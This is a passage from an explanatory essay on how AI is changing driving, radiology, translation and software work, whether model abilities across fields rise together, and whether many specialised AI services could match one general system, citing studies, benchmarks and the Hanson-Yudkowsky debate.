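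Breast screening suits AI unusually well because it involves answering the same question about a great many similar images. But a study published in 2013 found that radiologists in Vancouver hospitals spent only about 36% of their time interpreting images of any kind. They also supervise scans, advise other doctors, teach and carry out procedures such as biopsies. If software took over all the interpretation and nothing else changed, a department with 100 radiologists would still need about 64.

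No one has published the share of scans that AI reads alone, but it is certainly small. In a 2024 survey by the European Society of Radiology, 48% of respondents used AI in their clinical work, up from 20% in 2018, and most of them used it as an aid. Oxipit's ChestLink, which European regulators cleared in 2022, is one of the few products that work without a radiologist. It reports chest X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to people.

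General-purpose models are improving but have not yet displaced these tools. On a set of 50 difficult cases in autumn 2025, radiologists gave the right diagnosis 83% of the time and GPT-5 30%. A couple of months later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 51%, which was better than the trainee radiologists. Those models are already old, and the difficult cases are not typical of a radiologist's daily work.

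Radiologists have done well. Their average income in the United States was about $520,000 in 2025, according to the medical website Medscape. That was 48% more than in 2015, or perhaps 10% more after inflation. US hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025. The Mayo Clinic, which uses hundreds of AI models, employed 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. The Royal College of Radiologists estimated that Britain's health service had 29% fewer radiologists than it needed in 2024.

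Following Hinton's advice would have made this shortage worse. In 2025 he said that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That defence is partly fair, because AI does match radiologists at some kinds of reading. But his advice was about the whole occupation, and reading images is only part of it. He also did not account for demand, which has grown because populations are ageing and doctors order more scans.

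### Translation

Overconfident forecasts about translation go back to 1954, when researchers from Georgetown University and IBM had a computer translate some 60 Russian sentences. They suggested that machine translation might be solved within three to five years. In 1966 a committee advising the US government judged the results to be poor, and most of the funding disappeared as a result. The researchers in the 2016 survey expected that by 2024 AI would translate about as well as an amateur fluent in both languages. Their forecast was roughly right for widely spoken languages.

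Google Translate, like most of its competitors, was a narrow system for years. Since 2016 it has used neural networks trained on sentences paired with their translations. DeepL, a German company, used similar networks to produce translations that many professionals preferred.

General-purpose models then overtook the dedicated ones, although nobody had built them mainly to translate. At the 2024 round of WMT, the field's annual competition, human judges ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first in nine of the 11 language pairs. General-purpose models can also process a whole document at once, so terms stay consistent, and clients can tell them to write for children or to address the reader formally. They are weaker mostly in languages with little text online.

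Machines now translate far more text than people do, but most of it, such as restaurant reviews and social media posts, is text that nobody would have paid a translator for. In commercial work, translators often correct a machine's draft, which is called post-editing and usually pays less per word than a fresh translation. People still translate most novels, advertising slogans, contracts and certified documents, and interpreters still handle much of the live conversation in courts and hospitals.

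The losses are clearer in translators' earnings and commissions than in the number of translators. In a January 2024 survey by Britain's Society of Authors, 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. The survey was voluntary, and translators who had lost work had more reason to respond. *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff et al., 2025) avoids that problem by using job advertisements on a freelance platform. After ChatGPT appeared, demand for the skills it could most easily replace, including translation, fell by 20% to 50% relative to the previous trend, with the largest declines in short jobs.

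Employment held up better, at least at first. *Lost in Translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) compared parts of the United States where people took up Google Translate at different rates. It estimated that without the tool, the country would have gained about 28,000 more translation jobs between 2010 and 2023. The total number of translators still grew, because trade and migration created more work. The estimate mainly reflects narrow systems, since general-purpose models were not yet good for most of those years. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects jobs for interpreters and translators to grow by only about 2% between 2024 and 2034.

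### Software engineering

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. This came true about half a year late at one mid-sized software firm that was keen on AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there, and by April 2026 the firm was labelling about 90% of their pull requests as written by AI. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check before it becomes part of the main program.

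The AI systems that write software are general-purpose models with extra training on programming. Code is convenient for training because a computer can run it and check the result, whereas translations and diagnoses can rarely be checked automatically.

#### Twice as many changes

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the firm in He and colleagues' study asked engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. They reached 2.09 times the old level in the tenth month. The announcement itself made little difference. A developer's output rose by about 12% on starting to use AI and then kept growing with experience, doubling after around nine months of use.

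He and colleagues checked whether the increase had less flattering explanations. The engineers had not just cut their work into smaller pieces, since the additional pull requests were larger than before. Working on more days accounted for at most a fifth of the increase. However, the engineers chose when and how much to use AI, so the exact size of its effect is uncertain. A stricter comparison between developers in the same months found a gain of 1.5 times. The firm put no limit on spending for AI tools, so He and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound for other companies. There was hardly any gain in the firm's older code.

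The same people still checked the code, but each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests and increasingly approved them without comment. Automated review soon covered more of the code than human review. The share of changes that engineers later had to undo stayed flat, which is reassuring, but this measure would miss slower damage, such as a program that nobody on the staff understands.

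Studies of older tools found much smaller effects. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined three randomised trials with 4,867 developers and found that they completed 26% more tasks with a tool that suggested code as they typed, though the margin of error was wide. In another trial, experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with the AI tools of early 2025.

#### Fewer extra products

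Developers can submit more pull requests without releasing more software for people to use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the difference with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier who had not. The table shows their estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

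| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 |

Gains are smaller for measures closer to the finished product. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the stages that people still carry out, such as reviewing code and deciding when to publish. They estimate how easily code can replace this human effort, using a number called the elasticity of substitution. At zero, extra code would be useless without extra human effort, and at a very high value, code could replace the effort entirely. Their estimate is 0.25, which suggests that extra code adds little unless human effort also increases.

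A simplified version of their model shows how strong this limit is. Let X be the amount of code and H the human effort that goes into turning it into a product, both equal to 1 before AI, and give them equal weight. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is:

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If X doubles and H stays at 1, output rises by 21%. If X becomes infinite, output rises by only 26%. Any further gain requires speeding up the human stages or handing them to AI as well.

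Even the additional releases may not have been worth much. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but people's total use of new apps in the first three months did not rise in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more than three months to find them. These figures also exclude internal business software, where much of the benefit of AI could be.

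With one engineer in charge, Jarred Sumner, who created the programming tool Bun, AI ported 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. A port is a rewrite of an existing program, usually in another programming language. The work averaged nearly 49,000 lines a day, more than any engineer could read carefully, let alone write. But a port is close to the ideal job for a coding agent, because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do, so nobody had to find out what customers wanted or agree on a design.

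#### Programmers and developers

US employment statistics separate "computer programmers", who mainly write code to other people's designs, from "software developers", who also work out what to build. In the two years to early 2025, the number of programmers fell by more than a quarter, while the number of developers hardly changed. AI probably contributed to the fall, but interest rates had risen and technology companies were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic.

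Young developers have fared worst. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, 2025) found in payroll records that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak by July 2025, while employment of older developers kept growing. Beginners tend to get the small, clearly described tasks that AI does best. The same economic causes could also affect beginners most, since a firm that stops hiring has fewer young staff within a year or two.

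### Specialised or general-purpose systems?

| Profession | Main kind of system | What people still do | Jobs and pay so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | One specialised system | Nearly all driving; advice and maintenance for robotaxis | Few jobs lost; pay slipping in some robotaxi cities |
| Radiology | Many narrow tools | Nearly all final readings, procedures and advice | Shortages and high pay |
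| Translation | Dedicated systems, then general-purpose models | Correcting drafts; literary, legal and certified work | Less freelance work and lower earnings |
| Software engineering | General-purpose models with extra training | Choosing what to build, checking and releasing it | Fewer programmers and fewer young developers |

Waymo's car, a specialised system, has gone furthest towards replacing a person completely. It does all the driving on the streets where it operates, and nobody checks each turn beforehand. General-purpose models cover more of the tasks within a profession, but an engineer or translator usually reviews their work when mistakes would be expensive.

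The lead that specialised systems hold in driving and radiology may be temporary. In translation, specialised systems also led for years before a general-purpose model caught up, and in 2024 Waymo published research on a driving system built on Google's Gemini. Specialised systems have an advantage when a mistake can kill someone, because engineers can spend years testing one system on one job. They also had a head start in fields that depend on sensor and scanner data, which is scarcer on the web than text and code.

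Specialised systems that succeed in one profession have not spread to others. Waymo's system for cars cannot drive a lorry, which needs more room to stop and turn, and Waymo shelved its trucking programme in 2023 to concentrate on taxis. Another company, Aurora, is automating lorries with its own system. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Aurora plans to have 30,000 driverless lorries on US highways by 2030. Similarly, a radiology tool that finds bleeding in the brain does not help a cardiologist.

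Methods have spread between professions much more than the systems built with them. Google researchers introduced the transformer in a 2017 paper whose main test was translation, and nearly all present-day language models now use this network design, including those that write programs and summarise contracts. In software engineering the trained models have spread too, and companies sell lawyers and analysts the agents they developed for programmers. The previous section's benchmark results suggest that these agents are less reliable outside programming, so progress in programming agents carries over only partly to other professions.

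### Ability, liability, regulation and demand

Self-driving cars are limited mainly by their ability in unusual conditions. A regulator imposed California's freeway ban because the cars kept entering construction zones. Cost also matters. Researchers cited in Maryland Smith's *Why Uber’s Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026) found that platforms with human drivers remain more profitable than robotaxi operators. Uber's drivers bring their own cars and go home when business is slow, whereas Waymo has to pay for its fleet all day.

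Liability matters more in radiology. A radiologist signs each report and can be sued for missing a tumour, so a hospital that let software report alone would need someone else to accept that risk. Regulators also authorise each product for a stated use, which favours narrow tools over one that reads everything. Even without these rules, hospitals would still need radiologists for biopsies and for the scans that no tool can read reliably.

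Translation had the fewest protections. In most countries anyone can sell a translation without a licence, and a client who wants a cheap one can accept a few mistakes. There are exceptions, such as a 2024 US rule that required health providers receiving federal money to have a qualified person check machine translations of critical documents. But most commercial texts fall under no such rule, so AI could take paid work before it was as good as a professional.

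In software engineering, the limit is mostly the human work around the code. Regulation is light, and a mistake in an ordinary app is easy to fix. Companies could let AI review more of its own work, as He and colleagues' firm has begun to do, but they would then be relying on it to catch its own errors.

AI's effect on jobs in these professions depends on demand. If AI lets each radiologist read 20% more scans and doctors order 30% more, hospitals need about 8% more radiologists. If the number of scans doesn't grow, they need about 17% fewer. Ageing patients have kept up the demand for radiologists, while many of the people who used to hire translators have found that a free translation is good enough.

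## Do abilities in different fields rise together?

Progress in programming agents could also bring legal and accounting work close to automation, or it could leave most of that work untouched. If a model's abilities rise together, a system that can do all the work of one demanding profession is probably close to doing that of many others, and the stage between narrow AI and AGI will be short. If developers have to improve abilities in each field separately, domain-general systems could remain reliable in some professions and poor in the rest for years.

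Benchmark scores suggest that abilities in different fields rise together, since models that do well on one test usually do well on others. But individual models show large gaps between their abilities, and experiments show that training a model in one field helps it in only some of the others.

### How factor analysis works

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others because of a single general ability. His work led to factor analysis, a method of looking for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could have produced a table of scores. The scores below are invented.

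| Model | Maths | Coding | Law, case 1 | Law, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 25 | 70 |
| B | 40 | 45 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 65 | 55 | 40 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 90 | 70 |

In case 1, the models rank in the same order on all three tests, so one number per model can predict most of the table. A single factor explains about 98% of the variance, a measure of how much scores differ between models. In case 2, the law scores have no correlation with the others. The largest factor explains 67% of the variance, all of it in maths and coding, and a second factor is required to explain the law scores.

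The share reaches 67% in case 2 only because two of the three tests measure nearly the same thing, so it is not good evidence of a general ability. Real sets of benchmarks can mislead in the same way, since many consist largely of mathematics, coding and science questions.

These percentages come from principal component analysis, which accounts for all the variance in the scores. Factor analysis, a closely related method, accounts only for the variance that tests share, called common variance, so percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable.

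### One large factor

Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. The tests correlated positively with one another, as human intelligence tests do. Kearns, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), reports that a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

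Other researchers have found more than one factor. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) found three across only 29 models: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension, the largest, accounted for 33% of the common variance. Part of the disagreement comes from the rule for deciding how many factors to keep. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) points out that Maimon and colleagues kept eight using a looser rule.

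Recent analyses of leading models mostly find one dominant factor in benchmark scores. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks from different categories correlate almost as strongly (a median of 0.68) as those from the same category (0.79).

Zhu's data are the most useful for questions about work, because four of the 12 benchmarks, including GDPval, imitate paid or multi-step practical tasks. The scores come from the leaderboard of the testing company Artificial Analysis on 6 July 2026. Across the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, the first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variance, and the four work benchmarks did not form a separate factor. A configuration's average on the other 11 benchmarks predicted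 77% of the variance in its score on a work benchmark. Using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81%.

Zhu also describes a 2024 study in which Ruan and colleagues used principal components to predict how models would perform, including as agents. A model's exam results are therefore quite informative about how it will do on tests of professional work, though those tests leave out much of what a job involves.

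### Is the common factor only progress?

Benchmark tables mix small models with large ones and old models with new ones. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which pushes up the correlations between tests. In the same way, vocabulary scores and foot size correlate strongly among children aged 4 to 14 because both increase with age.

In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half the variation in the leading factor, which implies a correlation of about 0.71 between the two. Suppose that 12 tests each had this correlation with date and nothing else in common. Any two of them would still correlate at 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5. When k tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share of the variance is:

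(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With 12 tests and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to about 54% of the variance, which would seem to reflect a general ability even if none existed.

The real tests have an average correlation of 0.79, so release date is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When Zhu removed the part of each score that release date predicts, the first factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the change is wide, from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33. Kearns corrected for model size instead of release date in an older set of open models, which lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

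A forecaster can still use the part of the correlation that tracks release date. If developers have improved models in mathematics and law together for years, they may well continue to do so. But the correlation doesn't show whether work on mathematics improved the law scores or whether developers worked on both.

### What remains without general capability

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". In a deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In a contingent world, models have many abilities that each take separate work to improve, and developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Both worlds would produce much the same benchmark scores.

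Epoch AI removed the general component, which accounted for about half the variance in its data, to see how models still differed. Models scored high on the next component if they were good at using computers and acting as agents but weaker at video, vision and very hard mathematics. Several versions of Anthropic's Claude were at the top, and GPT-5 and versions of GPT-4o were near the bottom.

The result slightly favours the contingent explanation. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and that work had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. But the second component was only borderline statistically significant. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models, which could have distorted the pattern.

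Factor analysis cannot detect a weakness that every model shares. If all models scored zero on a test of long-term memory, their scores would not vary, and the test would have no effect on the factors. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. A group of models could have a very strong common factor and still be unable to do half of what people can.

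### The gaps in a model's profile

Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, popularised the phrase "jagged intelligence" in 2024 for models that could solve difficult mathematical problems but failed to identify 9.9 as larger than 9.11. Research on work had already described this kind of unevenness. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar.

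*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to measure the gaps between AI systems' abilities in different fields. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides that standard into ten abilities, following the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built from a century of factor analyses of test scores. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 would mean AGI.

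| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately and fluently | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

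Reasoning rose by 7 points and mathematics by 6, but three abilities did not improve. The most serious gap is long-term storage, which includes remembering a story after a delay and sticking to a user's correction in later sessions. An employee who forgot every correction overnight would struggle in almost any profession, even if they were good at mathematics.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers hide such gaps with "capability contortions", in which a strong ability stands in for a weak one. For example, a programmer can paste a whole code base into a model's working memory for each session because the model can't learn the code permanently. They consider this expensive and expect it to fail on work that builds up over weeks. However, a workaround may be good enough for a customer, so a low score for memory does not directly show which jobs AI cannot do.

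The total also depends on how one combines the scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that when the points are added up, a high score in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, both models would score zero overall because they score zero on memory storage. That is too harsh for systems people already find useful, but it reflects a missing ability that a total of 57 does not show.

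In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the framework's website. The profile is therefore well out of date, and the newest models may not have the same gaps.

### Time horizons in different fields

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares abilities across fields using the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated these horizons from nine existing benchmarks and from data on Tesla's driving software.

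The best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, mathematics contests and programming, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating websites and desktop programs were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's software was growing much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

A field that is far behind can still soon reach the leading field's current level if its horizon grows exponentially. A horizon 50 times shorter is about 5.6 doublings behind, so at four months per doubling, computer use would reach the programming level of 2025 in about two years. Programming would have advanced at the same rate, so the ratio between the two horizons would not change. The gap between programming and driving would grow about fivefold every year, because programming's horizon would double three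 times a year and driving's only 0.6 times.

These estimates are rough because METR often had to guess how long people would take and, for some benchmarks, had only one overall score per model. On one computer-use benchmark, 75% of the failures examined were traced to inaccurate mouse clicks, which may be easier to fix than poor planning. The comparison also includes almost nothing on management or nursing, two of the most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

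METR's newer measurements do not show whether the other fields have caught up, because its main tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks are also becoming too easy. In January, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It expects horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

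### Why mathematics and coding improve first

After a model has learned to predict text, developers improve it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. In one common method, GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times and a program marks every attempt. Training then makes better-than-average attempts more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely. If correct answers to a maths problem are marked 1 and wrong ones 0, and 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average mark is 0.25. Each correct answer is then 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below it, and GRPO rescales these differences before using them. If all 16 answers are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

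This requires a huge number of marks. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran an academic experiment with 200 training steps. Each step used 512 problems with 16 attempts at each, so one run needed about 1.6 million marks. A computer can mark maths answers and code for almost nothing. Lawyers spending five minutes on each of 1.6 million legal opinions would need more than 130,000 hours, and they would not always agree on the marks.

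Benchmarks tend to overstate AI progress. METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to improve AI performance on them through reinforcement learning. It expects real work in the same fields to be harder for AI.

Developers can extend the method to other professions, for example by paying experts to write marking schemes and having a second model apply them. Epoch AI notes that developers are investing heavily in training material for particular industries. It regards this as evidence for the contingent explanation, although developers might buy such material even if training in one industry also helped in others.

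### Does training in one field help in another?

The most direct test is to train a model only on mathematics and see what else improves. Huan, Li and colleagues did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and found gains in many other fields. Cheng and colleagues later trained the same model and one of Google's Gemma models on the same mathematics problems. The table gives scores before and after training, in per cent.

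| Test | Qwen, Huan and colleagues | Qwen, Cheng and colleagues | Gemma, Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 9.3 → 38.0 | 14.0 → 25.2 | 17.4 → 21.8 |
| Science questions | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Programming | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Planning | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
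| Recognising made-up answers | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

Such an experiment can easily mislead. Huan and colleagues recorded a 55-point gain in planning from a starting score of 10.7%, but Cheng and colleagues measured the untrained Qwen model at 54.3%. Most of the apparent gain therefore seems to come from how the test was run, and a gain of about 12 points is more believable.

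Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model improved on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics and got worse on six, while their Gemma model improved on four and got worse on ten. Both models had trained on the same problems, so the benefit to other fields depends on the starting model as well as the subject.

The training method also affects whether abilities rise together. Huan and colleagues also trained Qwen to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, a method called supervised fine-tuning. This model improved at mathematics, but its score for following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%, while the score of the model trained with reinforcement learning hardly changed.

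In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87% in the fields that the training covered and fell by 3.19% in other fields. Because these models differed in many ways, Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a single area. Training on mathematics improved coding and vice versa, but neither helped with law, finance or medicine. Training on knowledge-heavy subjects gave some benefit in mathematics and coding.

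*REASONING GYM* (2025) reports larger gains among formal subjects. Training on algorithmic puzzles raised scores by 29.1% in algebra and 22.3% in geometry. This fits Hu and colleagues' explanation that skills carry over when two fields call for similar reasoning.

Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen's reasoning before and after training by collecting 16 answers to each of 240 questions from each version and sorting them by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming problem, all 16 answers before training compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 after training used binary search, which is much faster. They suggest that training on mathematics makes some strategies more common at the expense of others, so performance improves in fields where the favoured strategies work well and declines in fields that need the neglected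 ones.

All these experiments used fairly small models (at most 32 billion parameters), and most of the training covered one or two fields. Leading developers train much larger models on many subjects at once, which may prevent the losses. The experiments are still the best evidence of how much a model improves in fields it wasn't trained in. The models improved some, mostly in fields similar to the one used in training. On this evidence, a system that automated programming would have a head start in engineering calculations or data analysis, but developers would probably have to train it separately for much of law or medicine.

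### Have the gaps narrowed?

In Hendrycks and colleagues' profile of ten abilities, GPT-4 scored zero on four and GPT-5 on only one. But the standard deviation of the scores rose slightly, from 2.7 to 3.1 points, and the gap between the best and worst abilities widened, because the strongest abilities reached the maximum while memory storage stayed at zero. Relative to the average score, the standard deviation fell by almost half.

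No comparable profile exists for the models of 2026. GPT-6 Astra's large gain on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 shows that a new model can greatly reduce a particular weakness. Progress outside software has been slower. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks, even as scores on software benchmarks for agents rose sharply.

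## Can many specialised systems do the work of a general one?

If a model excels at programming but stays poor at law or housework, developers can build a separate system for each gap and connect them all. A hospital works similarly. No single doctor can do everything the hospital does, but the hospital can treat nearly any patient because somebody knows where to send each one.

A hospital can treat a wide range of illnesses even if each of its doctors is a specialist. Similarly, a collection of AI systems has a general capability if, for any task a customer brings, some combination of its members can do it, even if every member is narrow. A general system would do all those tasks itself. The difference matters for forecasts because a collection could become as broad as AGI without containing an AGI. However, a fixed collection fails on tasks that no member was built for, so it also needs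 a way to extend itself.

### Drexler's services model

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, made the best-known case for such a collection in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He calls it "comprehensive AI services", or CAIS. A service is a task performed for a client, which may be a person or another program, and one of the services is making new services.

Suppose a port wants software to schedule its cranes, and none exists. One AI service interviews the managers about what they need, another designs and trains a scheduler, and others test it and improve it once it is in use. The resulting system can only schedule cranes, and the services that built it have not changed. In the usual picture of AGI, by contrast, a single agent would learn to schedule cranes and add this to its other skills.

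Drexler's argument has five main premises:

1. AI can gradually take over all human tasks, including those that make up AI research.
2. No single service needs every ability.
3. A general capacity to develop new services can meet any new demand, and this capacity can itself be a set of services.
4. Further services can coordinate the others so smoothly that the customer seems to be dealing with one system.
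5. Customers want results, so a single general agent would offer them nothing that a complete set of services could not.

The second premise is hard to dispute, since a self-driving car does not need to prove theorems. The third and fourth are more doubtful. The port's managers might forget to mention, for example, that the cranes stop in high winds. A service that interviews them has to notice such omissions, which may take broad knowledge and judgement.

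Drexler can accept this, because his model allows individual services to be domain-general and even to know more than any person. He thinks a translation service, for example, would benefit from a deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, which it would use only to translate. He mainly argues against the idea that advanced AI must be one self-modifying agent pursuing its own goals.

#### Filling the gaps

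Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a floor and each service as a tile that covers part of it. Similar tasks lie close together, and a broader service is a larger tile. A program could find the right service by describing tasks and services as lists of numbers and looking for the closest match. By 2019, one algorithm could find the 100 closest matches among more than 10 million such lists in milliseconds.

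A task that no existing specialised system covers goes to a service that trains new systems. This service can handle a wide range of tasks, but the first customer for each new task has to wait and pay for the data and computation. If this service fails too, the task goes to AI research services, which are broader but slower and more expensive.

#### Why divide the work?

Drexler expects specialisation to last because many bodies of knowledge are largely unrelated. A chemical company gains little from having one system handle its organic chemistry, accounting and customer relations, and separate systems can learn these subjects at the same time. He also doubted that developers could train one system on everything. Researchers in 2017 were struggling to transfer skills even between similar video games, and nobody could say what single objective they could use to train a system in both witty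 conversation and safe driving.

Two of Drexler's examples can also support the opposite view. A driving system may rarely see a child chase a ball into the road, so he suggests giving it a separate model of human behaviour that has also learned from playgrounds. But that is a reason to learn from many fields at once. He also cites a 2017 translation network in which a managing component passed pieces of each sentence to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. The experts developed specialities that nobody had assigned, but developers had trained the whole network as one system, so a division of labour doesn't require separately built products.

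### A compact core or many separate tools?

If generality came from a few principles, a developer who found them would have little use for a thousand separate services. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated mainly whether one AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom", but much of their disagreement was about what general ability consists of.

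Yudkowsky expected a few insights into a mind's architecture, or overall design, to produce ability in many fields at once. His main evidence was the difference between people and chimpanzees. Human brains seem to have a better architecture, which lets people do theoretical physics even though physics played no part in human evolution. Hanson thought architecture mattered less than accumulated knowledge and special-purpose components made by many companies. In his view, the human advantage was mostly a one-time gain from being able to build up knowledge through culture.

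People could do physics by using many specialised parts of the brain, each suited to a smaller job such as remembering, picturing shapes or following an argument. Their ability to do physics therefore does not prove that generality has a compact core. Hanson's tools do not have to correspond to whole professions either.

#### What each side made of AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, the forerunner of AlphaZero that played only Go. It used one neural network where AlphaGo had used two. It learned without handmade features or human games, yet it was superhuman after three days of playing against itself.

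Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. People had spent centuries working out how to play Go, and DeepMind's program got better when its developers discarded all of that knowledge. DeepMind had also not needed a market full of specialised components. The progress was faster than even Yudkowsky had expected, and he had lost money betting against it. He acknowledged that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system that a program can practise without limit. He also wrote that Hanson could still argue that the real world contains many facts that are hard to learn quickly.

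Hanson replied that computer science has always had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. He considered AlphaGo Zero another such tool. Most useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, and he expected the same of any system that could do every job in the economy. He thought the best evidence would be how complicated broad systems turn out to be, and that one simple system that played Go provided little evidence of this kind. He agreed that neither view could easily be proved wrong.

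Hanson was right that a Go program is weak evidence about the whole economy, but I think it is still some evidence. It showed that in at least one difficult field, a simple learning method could replace a great deal of human expertise.

Language models have since given both men some support. The models' basic design is simple, and one training method, predicting the next word, gives them some ability in hundreds of subjects, which favours Yudkowsky's view. But they learn from a huge amount of human writing, so accumulated knowledge turned out to matter as much as Hanson said. He was wrong mainly about how machines would acquire it. Companies did not have to build a component for each subject, because one network could learn most of the material at once.

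### Training on a task or generalising to it

Richard Ngo, who later proposed the t-AGI scale, described two ways of building capable systems in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). In the task-based approach, developers train a system on each task it will do. Ngo compares this with electricity, a general technology that still needs a separate device for each use. In the generalisation-based approach, developers train a system on some tasks so that it can do others with little or no further training. GPT-3 was an early example. People are a better one, since they do many jobs that did not exist when their brains evolved.

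Ngo gives running a company as an example of a job that calls for generalisation. There are few chief executives to learn from, and the results of a decision may take years to appear. The training experiment by Cheng and colleagues described in the previous section used about 1.6 million attempts at mathematics problems. The same number of five-year terms as chief executive would add up to about 8 million years.

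A supporter of the services model could divide the job into parts with more data, such as forecasting sales or drafting a budget. This would help, but somebody would still have to decide which forecast to trust when two disagree, or whether to close a factory that the staff are proud of. There is little data on such decisions, and a service that trains new systems can't produce one to make them if it has nothing to train it on. For such jobs, Drexler's model therefore also depends on components that generalise.

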